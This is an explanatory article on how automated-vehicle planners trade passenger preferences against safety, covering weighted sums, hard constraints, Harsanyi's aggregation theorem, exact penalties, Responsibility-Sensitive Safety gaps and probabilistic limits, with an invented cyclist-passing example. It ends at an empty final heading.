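# Safety constraints and priority among users in automated vehicle control

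## The problem: several occupants, one vehicle, one decision

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does the steering, braking and accelerating for at least part of a trip. In many designs, a program called the planner compares the manoeuvres open to the vehicle and picks one, many times a second. Several research groups now include passengers' preferences in that comparison, such as how fast they want to go, how much swaying they can tolerate and how much room they want around the car. This is fairly simple with one rider but harder with several, because a passenger who is late and a passenger who is carsick want different rides, and the car can make only one movement at a time.

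The problem with adding up everyone's scores and treating safety as one more entry in the sum is that the number of people in the car can then change how closely it passes someone outside.

### How a planner picks a manoeuvre

The textbook method is model predictive control, also called receding-horizon control. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the controller measures the vehicle's current state, predicts where different sequences of commands would lead over a short period (the horizon), and finds the sequence that minimizes an objective function over that period. It carries out only the first command, discards the rest, then measures again and solves the problem anew. This lets the vehicle respond to a cyclist who swerves, because each new plan starts from where the cyclist actually is. On current hardware, robots can run this loop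 tens or hundreds of times a second. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a slower version for a simulated highway car with one passenger, which looks 10 seconds ahead and replans every quarter of a second.

Many planners generate a large number of options and then choose among them. The planner in *Waypoints Matter* (Barbera, Artuñedo and Villagra, 2026) drew 4,000 candidate curves for each planning request, each running from the car's current position to a target point on the road ahead. With evenly spaced target points, an average of 400 to 711 candidates passed the validity checks, depending on the spacing. Several hundred requests, from randomly perturbed starting positions, yielded no valid candidate. The basic planner in *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) works from commands instead of target points.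 It randomly varies a reference set of commands, computes where each variant would take the vehicle, drops those with a predicted safety violation and scores the rest.

Planners differ in whether they discard or score trajectories first. *RACP* (2024) removes invalid trajectories and then selects the lowest-cost one left, while the racing planner in *SGTP* (2026) ranks all its candidates by cost and selects the lowest-cost one that passes the checks for track boundaries and collisions. Given the same candidates, costs and checks, both methods choose the same manoeuvre and differ only in how they compute it.

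A filter of this kind can remove options only if an admissible one remains. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a car that approaches an obstacle at speed with too short a planning horizon, brakes too late, and reaches a state from which no admissible plan exists. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what the car does in that case. The racing planner picks the candidate with the smallest combined violation. Mo and colleagues use a safety supervisor, a separate check that replaces the planner's command when it predicts a collision or a departure from the road within 1.5 seconds. If none of its alternatives passes either, the supervisor picks the one that delays the predicted violation longest.

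Waymo's commercial robotaxis also separate proposing from checking. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned model that generates trajectories and a separate onboard layer that verifies them. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, warned that competitors' growing reliance on single "end-to-end" systems introduces risks, though Waymo has a commercial interest in that warning. A car that runs on one network from camera to steering may have no list of candidate trajectories and no weights that an engineer could read off. In that case, the terms "weights" and "constraints" describe the car's behaviour more than its code.

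### Weights, constraints and priorities

A planner computes a weighted sum by multiplying each score by a number, called its weight, and adding the results. Some planners add up merits and look for the highest total, while others do the equivalent by adding up penalties and looking for the lowest. The planner in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025), for instance, adds penalties based on the path's length, its smoothness, its clearance from obstacles and its compliance with traffic rules. In such a sum, a shorter path can offset a smaller clearance.

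A hard constraint is a condition that a manoeuvre must meet to be considered at all. A soft constraint is one that the planner may break, but with a penalty. Mo and colleagues use both. Their planner may not plan a speed above 25 metres per second, an acceleration outside set limits or a position beyond the edges of the road. They treat collision risk as a soft constraint, with a penalty that starts when the predicted time to collision drops below 5 seconds and grows as that time gets shorter.

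A moment spent 2.5 seconds from a collision incurs a penalty of 0.25, as does a moment spent driving at 12.5 metres per second, half the permitted top speed. Collision risk and the passenger's preferences each carry half of the total weight, so the two moments count equally against a plan if the passenger cares only about speed. Mo and colleagues added their supervisor because the collision term is only a penalty.

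Whether a controller treats something as a constraint or a weight is a design decision, and importance alone does not settle it. Lim, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Personalized Autonomous Driving via Optimal Control with Clearance Constraints from Questionnaires*, ask a user how much distance they want from other vehicles in various situations, and turn the answers into constraints alongside the one against collisions. Their planner works out the applicable strategies in parallel, such as changing lanes ahead of a car or staying behind it, and selects the one that keeps the speed closest to 60 kilometres per hour. Their controller thus treats one rider's comfort as a strict condition, while the planner of Mo and colleagues weighs crash risk against other goals.

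Under a strict priority, or lexicographic order, the planner first compares its options on the top item and uses a lower item only to choose among options that tie on everything above it. If safety ranks above comfort, no gain in comfort can justify any loss of safety.

Satisfaction is how well the ride matches what a user wants, and researchers measure it in different ways. *User-Driven Adaptation* (2024) had 20 participants watch videos of simulated drives rather than ride in a vehicle. They rated each route from 1 to 5 and could complain about noise, bumps or distance. The system began with near-equal weights on efficiency, scenery and road condition, with none for safety, and adjusted them after complaints. Complaints fell from 20 on the first map to 11 on the second and 2 on the third. Mo and colleagues instead infer satisfaction from an emotion score, assuming that a passenger prefers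 the trip with the higher average score. In their simulations a formula produces the score, and for one simulated passenger the score is the car's speed.

Expected harm is the probability of an injury multiplied by its severity, summed over the possible outcomes for one person. In a made-up example, a manoeuvre gives a cyclist a 1 in 1,000 chance of a broken wrist, with a severity of 10, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, with a severity of 1,000. Each outcome contributes 0.01, so the expected harm is 0.02. A minor injury and a much less likely death can count equally, depending on the severity values somebody has chosen.

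### Occupants, users and the people outside

An occupant is a person riding in the vehicle. A user is anyone whose preferences or requests the vehicle takes as input. The two groups overlap, but a sleeping child is an occupant who gives no instructions, and a person who booked the ride from an office across town is a user who is not on board. An affected person is anyone the vehicle's motion can hurt. These include occupants, as well as pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars, who have no say in the settings.

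A user's instructions also affect people outside the vehicle. *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the road scene and the purpose of the trip stayed fixed and only the passenger's driving objective changed. Under "aggressive" the car overtook earlier, and under "conservative" it kept a larger gap to the vehicle in front. This is only one illustration, but it shows that a passenger's comfort setting also changes how much space the car leaves other vehicles.

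Experts disagree about how far vehicles should accommodate such requests. In interviews for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), one expert wanted vehicles to adapt to individual passengers on questions such as whether to overtake. Another pointed out that a vehicle that prioritized zero risk might not move at all, so some trade-off between safety and reaching the destination is unavoidable.

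People outside an automated car can judge its manoeuvres differently from its planner, even when nobody gets hurt. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) gives the example of an automated car that overtakes a slower vehicle through that vehicle's blind spot and cuts in ahead. The automated car may calculate that the manoeuvre is low-risk while the people in the slower vehicle feel far from safe. The researchers propose a planner that can minimise risk from the perspective of any road user, including the people in the other vehicle.

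Regulators also treat people outside the vehicle as a separate group. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. The draft text defined "Other Road User". An expert from Sentient Futures proposed widening that definition to include animals, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website on vehicle regulation.

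### The cyclist example

The following case and its numbers are invented. A car with three occupants comes up behind a cyclist. It can wait behind the cyclist (P), pass later with 1.5 metres of clearance (Q), or pass now with 0.6 metres (R). Occupant A is in a hurry, occupant B is mildly impatient, and occupant C is carsick and wants as little swerving as possible. Each occupant scores each option out of 10, and each option also gets a safety score out of 10.

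| | P: wait | Q: pass later, 1.5 m | R: pass now, 0.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupant A (hurried) | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Occupant B | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Occupant C (carsick) | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Safety | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Average, three occupants and safety | 6.25 | 7.00 | 6.25 |
| Average with two more occupants like A | 4.83 | 6.67 | 7.50 |

With all four rows weighted equally, Q scores highest, with 7.00 against 6.25 for each of the others. It seems a sensible compromise, since A and B prefer R and C prefers P. Its lead is fragile, however, because it depends entirely on the safety row. Without that row, the occupants' average scores are 5.00 for P, 6.33 for Q and 7.67 for R, the close pass.

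Now two more people get in, both in as much of a hurry as A, and all rows are still weighted equally. R now has the highest average, 7.50. (One extra passenger would have been enough, since the averages would then be 5.40, 6.80 and 7.00.) The cyclist is in the same place, the gap is still 0.6 metres and R still scores 2 for safety, but safety's share of the total weight has fallen from 1/4 to 1/6 because there are more rows. A designer could get the same result with a single occupant by adding separate scores for punctuality and average speed.

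Researchers tend to start with equal weights when they have no particular reason to choose others, though an engineer will object that no one would give safety the same weight as one passenger's mood. A heavier weight on safety would have kept R out here, and a strict priority for safety would have ruled out averaging altogether. Mo and colleagues fix the weight on collision risk so that learning about the passenger cannot reduce it. A published case shows the problems equal weights can cause.

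In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) simulated a car behind a cyclist riding at 5 kilometres per hour on a road where the markings forbid overtaking. They compared staying behind with overtaking with a small, medium or large gap. They scored each option for a policymaker who wants the car to keep to its lane, a driver who wants to save time, and the cyclist, who wants clearance and dislikes being followed for long. With the three weighted equally, the small-gap overtake scored highest and staying behind scored lowest.

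This result is stranger than the invented one because the cyclist has a row of their own here and the close pass still wins. The formulas partly explain it. Waiting costs the driver time and, after a while, reduces the cyclist's comfort too, so two of the three scores fall the longer the car stays put. Each score is averaged over the whole trajectory, so the quieter moments before and after offset a few bad ones beside the cyclist. The lane rule is also soft, since a car 3.5 metres out of position, a full lane width, still keeps about half of the policymaker's score for that moment.

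Suryana and colleagues present the illegal pass as a tension that their method reveals, without endorsing it. They note that a police officer might regard compliance as a yes-or-no matter. They also found that small shifts in the weights could abruptly change which option won. The simulation shows that a close pass can win under equal weights, even in a scoring method that researchers designed with the cyclist in mind. No real cyclist or driver supplied any of the scores, however, so its results don't establish what people on that road would want.

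The cyclist example leaves three questions open: what a vehicle must never give up, however many people on board would gain; whose wishes come first when the occupants disagree with each other or with an absent user; and whether the aim is less harm or more satisfaction. In the table, P is best on safety, R is best for the occupants taken together, and Q wins only while the weights happen to balance the two.

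## What a weighted sum of preferences can and cannot guarantee

Engineers have good practical reasons to add up weighted scores. The objective fits on one line, a new passenger or comfort measure adds only one term, and a standard solver can minimize the total in a single run. A planner that enforces a strict priority exactly has to solve one optimization problem for each level of rules, in order, and then another for ordinary goals such as keeping up speed. With three levels of rules, it solves four problems for every decision instead of one.

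*Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) compares the speed of weighted and strict versions of model predictive control (MPC) in simulation, with levels for safety, law and comfort. The weighted version took a median of 1.14 seconds per decision and the strict version 10.85 seconds. Both are unoptimized research prototypes and far slower than the tenth of a second available, so only the ratio of their times means much.

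### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

The moral case for summing comes from economics. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) derived a weighted sum of people's utilities from conditions stated without reference to addition.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) lists four conditions that apply both to each person's ranking of prospects, meaning options with uncertain outcomes, and to the overall moral ranking. Each ranking must cover every pair of prospects (Completeness) and must not run in circles (Transitivity). Mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others must not change which of them is better (Independence). If a first prospect is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first must still be better than the second after a small enough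 chance of the third is mixed into it (part of Continuity). A further condition, ex-ante Pareto, links the individual rankings to the overall one. If a prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

In the proof, Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. Ann likes an apple exactly as much as a gamble that gives her a banana with probability *a* and a coconut otherwise, so *a* is her utility for an apple. Bob's utility for a strawberry, *s*, is defined the same way. Overall value runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. Let *w* be the overall value when Ann gets a banana and Bob gets a coconut, and *v* the overall value when the fruits are swapped. The overall value is then *aw* when Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a coconut, and *sv* when Bob gets a strawberry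 and Ann gets a coconut.

In one coin toss, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, while tails gives both of them coconuts. In another, heads gives only Ann her fruit and tails gives only Bob his. Ann and Bob each have an even chance of getting their fruit in either toss, so by the Pareto condition the tosses are equally good. If *x* is the value of both getting their fruit, the first toss is worth *x*/2 and the second is worth (*aw* + *sv*)/2. Therefore *x* = *aw* + *sv*, which is a weighted sum.

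The strong form of the Pareto condition ensures that the weights are positive. Mongin (1994) states the theorem with a weaker condition, under which prospects that are equally good for everyone are equally good overall. This condition still yields a weighted sum but does not require the weights to be positive, so one passenger's enjoyment could count against a route.

Continuity, one of Harsanyi's premises, rules out a strict priority for safety. Under such a priority, a smooth safe ride beats a bumpy safe ride, but adding any chance of a less safe ride makes the smooth one worse. Continuity requires that the smooth ride remain better if the added chance is small enough. Someone who wants strict priority will therefore reject this premise and need not accept Harsanyi's conclusion. In defence of the premise, people accept small extra risks whenever they drive somewhere for convenience, and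 few think this is a mistake.

Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* states Harsanyi's theorem for a fixed population, so the theorem gives no rule for changing the weights when two more people get into the car. The weighted sum also includes everyone in that population. If the population is everyone the manoeuvre affects, it includes the cyclist, and the theorem does not support a planner that adds up only the occupants' scores.

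Greaves cites an objection to the Pareto condition from Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who argue that people have authority over their own tastes but that their beliefs about facts deserve no such deference. A hurried passenger, for example, may favour the close pass only because they think 0.6 metres is plenty of room.

### Comparing one person's score with another's

The theorem shows that some set of weights exists without comparing Ann's utility with Bob's. Each person's utilities come from that person's own ranking, and the zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary. Choosing the weights, however, still involves a comparison. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) explains that a plain sum requires comparable utility differences (whether Ann's gain is larger than Bob's loss) but not comparable levels (whether Ann is better off than Bob). Greaves accepts the criticism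 that the theorem on its own supports only a weighted sum, with no guarantee that everyone counts equally.

In the cyclist example, the winning option depends on how each passenger's scores are scaled. Suppose only A, who is in a hurry, and C, who is carsick, are on board. Their raw scores add up to 11 for waiting (P), 13 for the later pass (Q) and 15 for the close pass (R), so R wins. Stretching C's scores over the full range, so that C's favourite gets 10 and least favourite gets 0, changes the totals to 12, 11 and 10. P then wins, although C's preferences have not changed. If A's scores are stretched in the same way as well, all three options tie at 10.

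Amartya Sen and John Weymark also objected that Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between gambles and so may not measure well-being. Greaves replies that before decision theory the word "well-being" did not refer to any one precise quantity, so Harsanyi was entitled to supply one. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) instead starts from a separate utilitarian ranking of risk-free options, and shows that an observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must rank social states by a weighted version of the sum behind that ranking.

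Neither reply helps much with a passenger's rating from 1 to 5 or an emotion score that software infers from a face. Nobody derived those numbers from preferences between gambles, so a designer who cites Harsanyi to justify adding them up also needs to argue that they behave like his utilities. Harsanyi thought that people make serious errors when they compare utilities, but that critics exaggerate the difficulty for ordinary pleasures and calamities, a category that seems to include being late and being carsick.

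### How heavy the safety weight has to be

A designer can give safety a fixed share L of the total weight and give the occupants' mean satisfaction the remaining 1 − L, so that safety's share does not shrink as more people get in.

Suppose R scores D points higher than Q on mean satisfaction and S points lower on safety. R ranks above Q as long as (1 − L)D is greater than LS, so R is excluded only if L exceeds D/(D + S).

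With the original three occupants, D is 1.33 and S is 7, so any L above 0.16 keeps the car from squeezing past. With five occupants, mean satisfaction is 6.2 for Q and 8.6 for R, so D rises to 2.4 and the threshold to 0.255. At L = 0.25, R scores 6.95 and Q scores 6.90, so the car squeezes past. A fixed share for safety keeps additional occupants from diluting its weight, but the outcome still depends on who is in the car.

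The threshold also moves with the size of the safety loss. If R's safety score were 8 instead of 2, S would be 1 and L would have to exceed 0.706. As S shrinks towards zero, the threshold approaches 1, the point at which the passengers' wishes count for nothing. No single weight below 1 covers every case. (If safety scores came only in whole points, any L above 10/11 would do, since D can never exceed 10. Clearances and collision risks vary continuously, though.)

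A weighted sum limits how much safety a planner can trade for satisfaction. If safety has weight L, satisfaction has weight 1 − L, and satisfaction runs from 0 to 10, the chosen option can score at most 10(1 − L)/L points lower on safety than the safest available option. At L = 0.9, that is about 1.1 points. Because this limit is relative to the available options, it doesn't ensure that the chosen option meets a fixed standard. If a legal minimum falls between safety scores of 8 and 9, a planner with this weight can still choose an option that scores 8 when one that scores 9 is available.

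A heavier weight on safety also has a drawback. P has a mean satisfaction of 3.8 and a safety score of 10. Q scores 2.4 points higher than P on satisfaction and one point lower on safety, and R, with its safety score still at 8, differs from Q by the same amounts. The car therefore makes the close pass if the weight is below 0.706 and waits behind the cyclist if it is above 0.706. At exactly 0.706, all three options tie, so no weight makes the later pass the outright winner. A designer who wants the later pass can set a limit that requires a safety score of at least 9, then pick the option that the occupants like best.

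### Compromises that no weights select

A weighted sum can also rule out a compromise between two occupants, whatever the weights. Suppose three settings for the ride give them scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If the first occupant has weight *w* and the second 1 − *w*, the weighted sums are 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so no weights select (4, 4). The same is true of any compromise below the straight line between (10, 0) and (0, 10). A compromise worth (6, 6) lies above that line and would win under equal weights.

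Someone who accepts Harsanyi's premises will not see this as a fault. If the scores are utilities, a coin toss between the two extremes gives each occupant an expected score of 5. That beats the 4 each gets from the compromise, so the toss is better by the Pareto condition. The compromise therefore cannot be better than both extremes, because Independence would then make it better than the toss. This argument is reasonable for two people who share a car every day and can take turns, but when two strangers share a single ride, the toss still leaves one of them with a score of 0.

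Designers who want the compromise can instead maximize the lowest score or the product of the scores. Both rules choose (4, 4), since the extremes have a lowest score of 0 and a product of 0. Harsanyi points out that the first rule, which he discusses in the form John Rawls gave it, requires comparable levels of utility, because the planner has to know who is worst off. The product rule needs no common unit, since doubling one person's scores doubles every product without changing their ranking, but it does need a meaningful zero for each person.

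Neither rule protects the cyclist. The table below applies them to the original scores with five occupants.

| Five occupants | P: wait | Q: pass later, 1.5 m | R: pass now, 0.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean satisfaction | 3.8 | 6.2 | 8.6 |
| Lowest occupant score | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Product of occupant scores | 288 | 9,072 | 40,000 |
| Lowest score, safety included | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Product, safety included | 2,880 | 81,648 | 80,000 |

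Without a safety row, the product rule selects R, the close pass. The worst-off rule selects Q, but only because passenger C feels sick. If C gets out, the lowest score for R rises to 8 and the worst-off rule selects R too.

Including safety as another row helps in this case but does not set a safety limit. Suppose oncoming traffic rules out Q. Under the worst-off rule, P (waiting) and R (the close pass) then tie at 2, because a bored passenger's 2 for waiting counts the same as the cyclist's 2 for safety. If one passenger rated waiting at 1, the car would make the close pass. When Q is available, it leads narrowly under the product rule, but adding a sixth occupant who scores like A would reverse the result, by 800,000 to 489,888. A safety score of zero would veto an option under the product rule by making its whole product zero, but R's safety score is 2.

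### Penalties that hold a limit

Under some conditions, a penalty inside a sum can enforce a limit exactly. Suppose a car at a junction edges forward to see past a hedge. The best view is 3 metres beyond the line, but the car may go no more than 1 metre beyond it. If *x* is the distance beyond the line, the planner must minimize (*x* − 3)² subject to *x* ≤ 1, and the answer is *x* = 1.

A linear penalty in place of the limit adds *c*(*x* − 1) whenever *x* is above 1. At 1 metre, edging forward improves the view term at a rate of 4 per metre. A slope *c* of 4 or more cancels that gain, and the car stops at exactly 1 metre. With a slope of 3, it stops at 1.5 metres.

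A quadratic penalty adds *r*(*x* − 1)² instead. The car then stops at (3 + *r*)/(1 + *r*), which is 2 metres for *r* = 1, 1.2 metres for *r* = 9 and 1.02 metres for *r* = 99. It never reaches 1 metre, because the penalty for the first millimetre over the limit is almost zero and that millimetre still improves the view.

This also explains why no safety weight covered every case in the cyclist example. A finite weight works if D/S, the satisfaction gained for each point of safety lost, has an upper bound. In the junction example, the gain per metre over the limit is never more than 4, so some finite weight on a linear penalty is always enough. With a squared penalty, the gain per unit of penalty grows without bound as the violation shrinks, so no finite weight is enough.

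Control engineers call a penalty exact if it gives the same answer as the hard constraint whenever that constraint can be met. For a single soft constraint, the penalty's slope has to exceed the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the objective would improve if the limit were relaxed. Here the multiplier is 4. *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000) is the standard reference for this threshold. Exact penalties are useful because the planner still gets an answer when the limit cannot be met, for instance when the car has already rolled 2 metres past the line.

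But the multiplier changes with the situation. If the best view were 6 metres beyond the line, the slope would have to be at least 10. An engineer who picks one slope in advance therefore needs to know the largest multiplier the car will ever meet. Picking an enormous slope to be safe can cause other problems. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* gives an example in which a large linear term can be detrimental.

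### When weights reproduce a strict order

Hajieghrary and colleagues at Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company, extend this threshold from one limit to several levels of rules. Switching from the plan that the strict order selects to another feasible plan can change the violations at each level and the ordinary driving cost. The strict-order plan minimizes the weighted sum exactly when, for every such switch, the changes in violations, each multiplied by its level's weight, plus the change in driving cost add up to zero or more.

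They prove a geometric version of this condition, assuming that the best plans exist, the strict-order plan is unique, and the problem is convex. In a convex problem, the average of two permitted plans is also permitted, and its costs and violations are no greater than the average of theirs. If several plans tie for the lowest weighted sum, the solver may return one other than the strict-order plan, so always getting the strict-order plan also requires a unique minimum.

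With linear penalties and linear limits, a computer can test a set of weights by solving one linear program. It can also search for weights that pass with a margin. Hajieghrary and colleagues call the result of the test a certificate. With squared penalties, they prove that no finite weight is exact when a limit restricts the plan. The remaining violation shrinks in proportion to one over the weight, as it does at the junction.

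One of their worked examples shows that a higher-priority rule doesn't always need a far larger weight. The example maximizes 2*y* + *z*, where *y* and *z* are numbers between 0 and 10. The top rule is *y* + *z* ≤ 8 and the second is *y* ≤ 3. Applying the rules in strict order gives (3, 5), and so does a weighted sum with any two weights above 1, including equal ones. Because both rules can hold at once here, the penalties for breaking them only have to exceed the resulting gain in 2*y* + *z*. Engineers often assume that each higher level needs a much larger weight, and the team's own default weights were 1,000, 100 and 10.

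Hajieghrary and colleagues looked for valid weights in real driving scenes from nuPlan, a simulation benchmark. They found a usable certificate for 11 of 14 types of scene. In nine of those, the central set of valid weights was nearly equal across the levels, at ratios of 1:1:1 or about 2:1:1. In three of the nine, though, the equal weights are the midpoint of the range the researchers allowed, from 1 to 100 million, so they reflect that range more than they reflect driving. A separate, more informative check found that the default weight of 10 for comfort was too low in two types of scene, where comfort needed about 89 or more.

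A certificate covers only one decision and soon stops being valid. No single set of weights reproduced the strict order at every sampled moment of any episode. In one episode sampled every tenth of a second, only 9 of 82 certificates were still valid at the next step. The likely reason is that the set of rules limiting the plan changed between consecutive moments in 140 of 143 cases. In two types of scene where that set stayed the same, some weights passed at every moment tested, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no weights worked for a whole episode.

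The theorem also requires convexity, which fails when a car can pass a cyclist on either side, because the average of the two paths goes through the cyclist. Steering also makes the problem nonconvex, so the team's planner solves an approximate problem in which the car's motion is linearized around its current plan. The theorem applies to each approximate problem, so it can be used to certify weights for adjusting a pass already under way, but it offers no guarantee about the choice between passing and waiting.

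In simulated drives, weights from the certificates made the planner behave more like the strict planner, though still not very much like it. The share of its legal-rule violations that matched the strict planner's rose from 23% with the default weights to 46%. Another version switches to the strict method when a check that needs little computation suggests that the certificate has lapsed. The check caught 55% of lapses, but this version still did better than the strict planner in nine of 11 scenes when total violations were compared level by level from the top.

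The researchers treat that last result as exploratory. One plausible explanation is that the strict planner finds the best plan for each moment, but a series of such plans need not produce the best drive. The weakness of squared penalties had less effect than the theory might suggest. Squared penalties increased comfort violations, but the researchers could not detect a difference at the safety levels.

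## How safety constraints are specified

With a hard constraint, the designer does not have to find weights that work at every moment. In the cyclist example, a rule that the car must leave at least 1.5 metres rules out the close pass (R) regardless of how many people are on board. But someone has to write the rule in a form that software can check, and the usual forms guarantee different things.

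### Limits on distance, speed and acceleration

The simplest safety constraint is an inequality on a quantity the planner predicts, such as clearance ≥ 1.5 metres or speed ≤ 25 metres per second. The planner checks the inequality at each step of its horizon. If it finds a plan, every limit holds at every checked step, provided the car and everyone around it move as predicted.

A planner that checks constraints only at intervals can also miss violations between checks. For example, a car going 15 metres per second faster than a cyclist is alongside for only about 0.4 seconds, so a planner that checks every half second could miss the whole pass.

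Many limits apply only in certain situations. Lim and colleagues multiply each clearance limit by a switch, which is 1 when the situation it describes holds and 0 otherwise, and require the product to be at least zero, so a limit that is switched off is always met. The other vehicle can be slower or faster, in front or behind, and in one of three lanes, while the user's own car can keep its lane or move left or right. That makes 36 combinations at each step, and about 3.7 quadrillion over ten steps. Because there are so many, the planner fixes the situation in advance for each of up to 32 strategies. It also assumes that other vehicles hold their speed, so if the car in front brakes hard, the real gap will be smaller than the planned one.

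### The minimum gap in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A single fixed following distance would be too long in a traffic jam or too short on a motorway. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, instead derive the distance from a worst case. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), comes from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. In the worst case, the leading car brakes as hard as the model allows, while the follower speeds up throughout its reaction time and then brakes as gently as the model allows. The smallest safe gap is

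*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *ρa*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*,

or zero if that comes out negative. Here *v* is the follower's speed, *u* the leader's speed, *ρ* the reaction time and *a* the follower's greatest acceleration during it. The follower brakes at no less than *b* and the leader at no more than *B*.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) and the follower's reaction time is 0.5 seconds. If the follower accelerates at *a* = 2 m/s² while reacting, it covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second. It then brakes at *b* = 4 m/s² and needs another 21²/8 = 55.1 metres to stop. The leader brakes at *B* = 8 m/s² and stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The gap must be at least the follower's total distance minus the leader's, which is about 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of driving at the initial speed.

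The assumed braking changes this figure a great deal.

| Follower brakes at no less than | Leader brakes at no more than | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 32.0 m |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| 4 m/s² | no limit | 65.4 m |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| 3 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 58.8 m |
| 2 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 95.5 m |

The last row shows how a passenger's comfort can affect a safety limit. If the car treated a carsick passenger's preference for gentle braking as a hard limit of 2 m/s², even in an emergency, it would need more than twice the original gap. A designer can avoid this by lifting the comfort limit when the car has to brake for safety.

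RSS makes the safety guarantee last by also specifying what the follower must do when the gap gets too short. The follower may use up its reaction time but must then brake at *b* or harder until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. This braking is always enough, because the gap was still safe just before the rule took effect. The same argument then applies to the next encounter. A planner that checks only the next ten seconds does not guarantee safety after that.

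The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. If the follower keeps exactly 40.4 metres from the leader and the leader brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 m/s², then in the worst case the follower needs 5 more metres to stop and hits the stationary leader at about 6.3 m/s. A follower that reacts faster or brakes harder than in the worst case may still stop in time.

RSS also has a formula for cars that approach each other, which matters if passing a cyclist takes the car into the oncoming lane. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with the same reaction time, and brake at 4 m/s², the minimum gap is about 131 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think the car on the wrong side should brake harder than the other. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, states separate safety theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and in opposite directions. It assumes that a car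 has to stop and change gear before the pair can switch from one case to the other.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) guarantees only that a car that follows its rules will not cause a collision. A car surrounded by others on a busy highway cannot prevent one of them from steering into it, and a rule against ever being in that position would prevent the car from driving at all.

### Limits on probability

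Sensors measure the cyclist's position with some error, so a planner may only be able to establish that a clearance is probably large enough. A chance constraint requires the probability of a violation to stay below a set level, such as P(clearance < 1.5 metres) ≤ 0.01. If the error in the predicted clearance follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the car has to aim for 1.5 + 2.33 × 0.3, or about 2.2 metres. Lowering the limit to 1 in 1,000 raises the target to 2.43 metres.

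The constraint limits how often violations happen but not how severe they are, since a clearance of 1.49 metres and a collision each count as one violation. A limit on each step also allows more risk than the same limit on the whole manoeuvre. With ten steps and a 1% limit on each, the chance of at least one violation can be as high as 10%.

Very small probabilities are hard to verify. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and argue that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing this from road data alone would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and they would restart the count after every change to the planning software. Even an accident-free test as long as the target average time between accidents would be weak evidence, because a car that just meets the target has about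 a 37% chance of completing it without an accident. A chance constraint avoids some of this difficulty by calculating the probability from a model, but the result depends on how well the model describes rare errors, for which there is the least data.

### Rules about time

Some rules apply over a stretch of driving, such as a rule that the car must keep 1.5 metres from the cyclist throughout the pass and be back in its lane within eight seconds. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such rules, with operators for "always" and "eventually" over a stated period. Each formula has a margin of satisfaction, often called its robustness. For an "always" rule, this is the lowest value over the period, and for an "eventually" rule, it is the highest. When two rules are joined by "and", the combined margin is the smaller of the two.

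If a rule requires at least 1.5 metres of clearance and the clearance during a pass runs 1.9, 1.7, 1.6 and 1.8 metres, the rule's margin is 0.1 metres. A positive margin means the rule holds, and would still hold if every measurement were off by less than that margin. A single moment at 1.4 metres makes the margin negative, however large the clearance is during the rest of the pass. The margin depends on the smallest clearance, whereas the simulation by Suryana and colleagues uses averaging.

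When a formula mixes units, the choice of units affects which margin is smallest. If the car is 0.1 metres inside its clearance limit and 2 metres per second below its speed limit, the clearance margin is the smaller number. Measured in centimetres, the clearance margin would be 10, and the speed margin would be smaller. A designer therefore has to scale the margins, which works much like setting weights. Planning with such formulas is also slow. Lim and colleagues considered using signal temporal logic to handle all their situations in one problem, but rejected it because of the computation involved.

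### Barriers and supervisors

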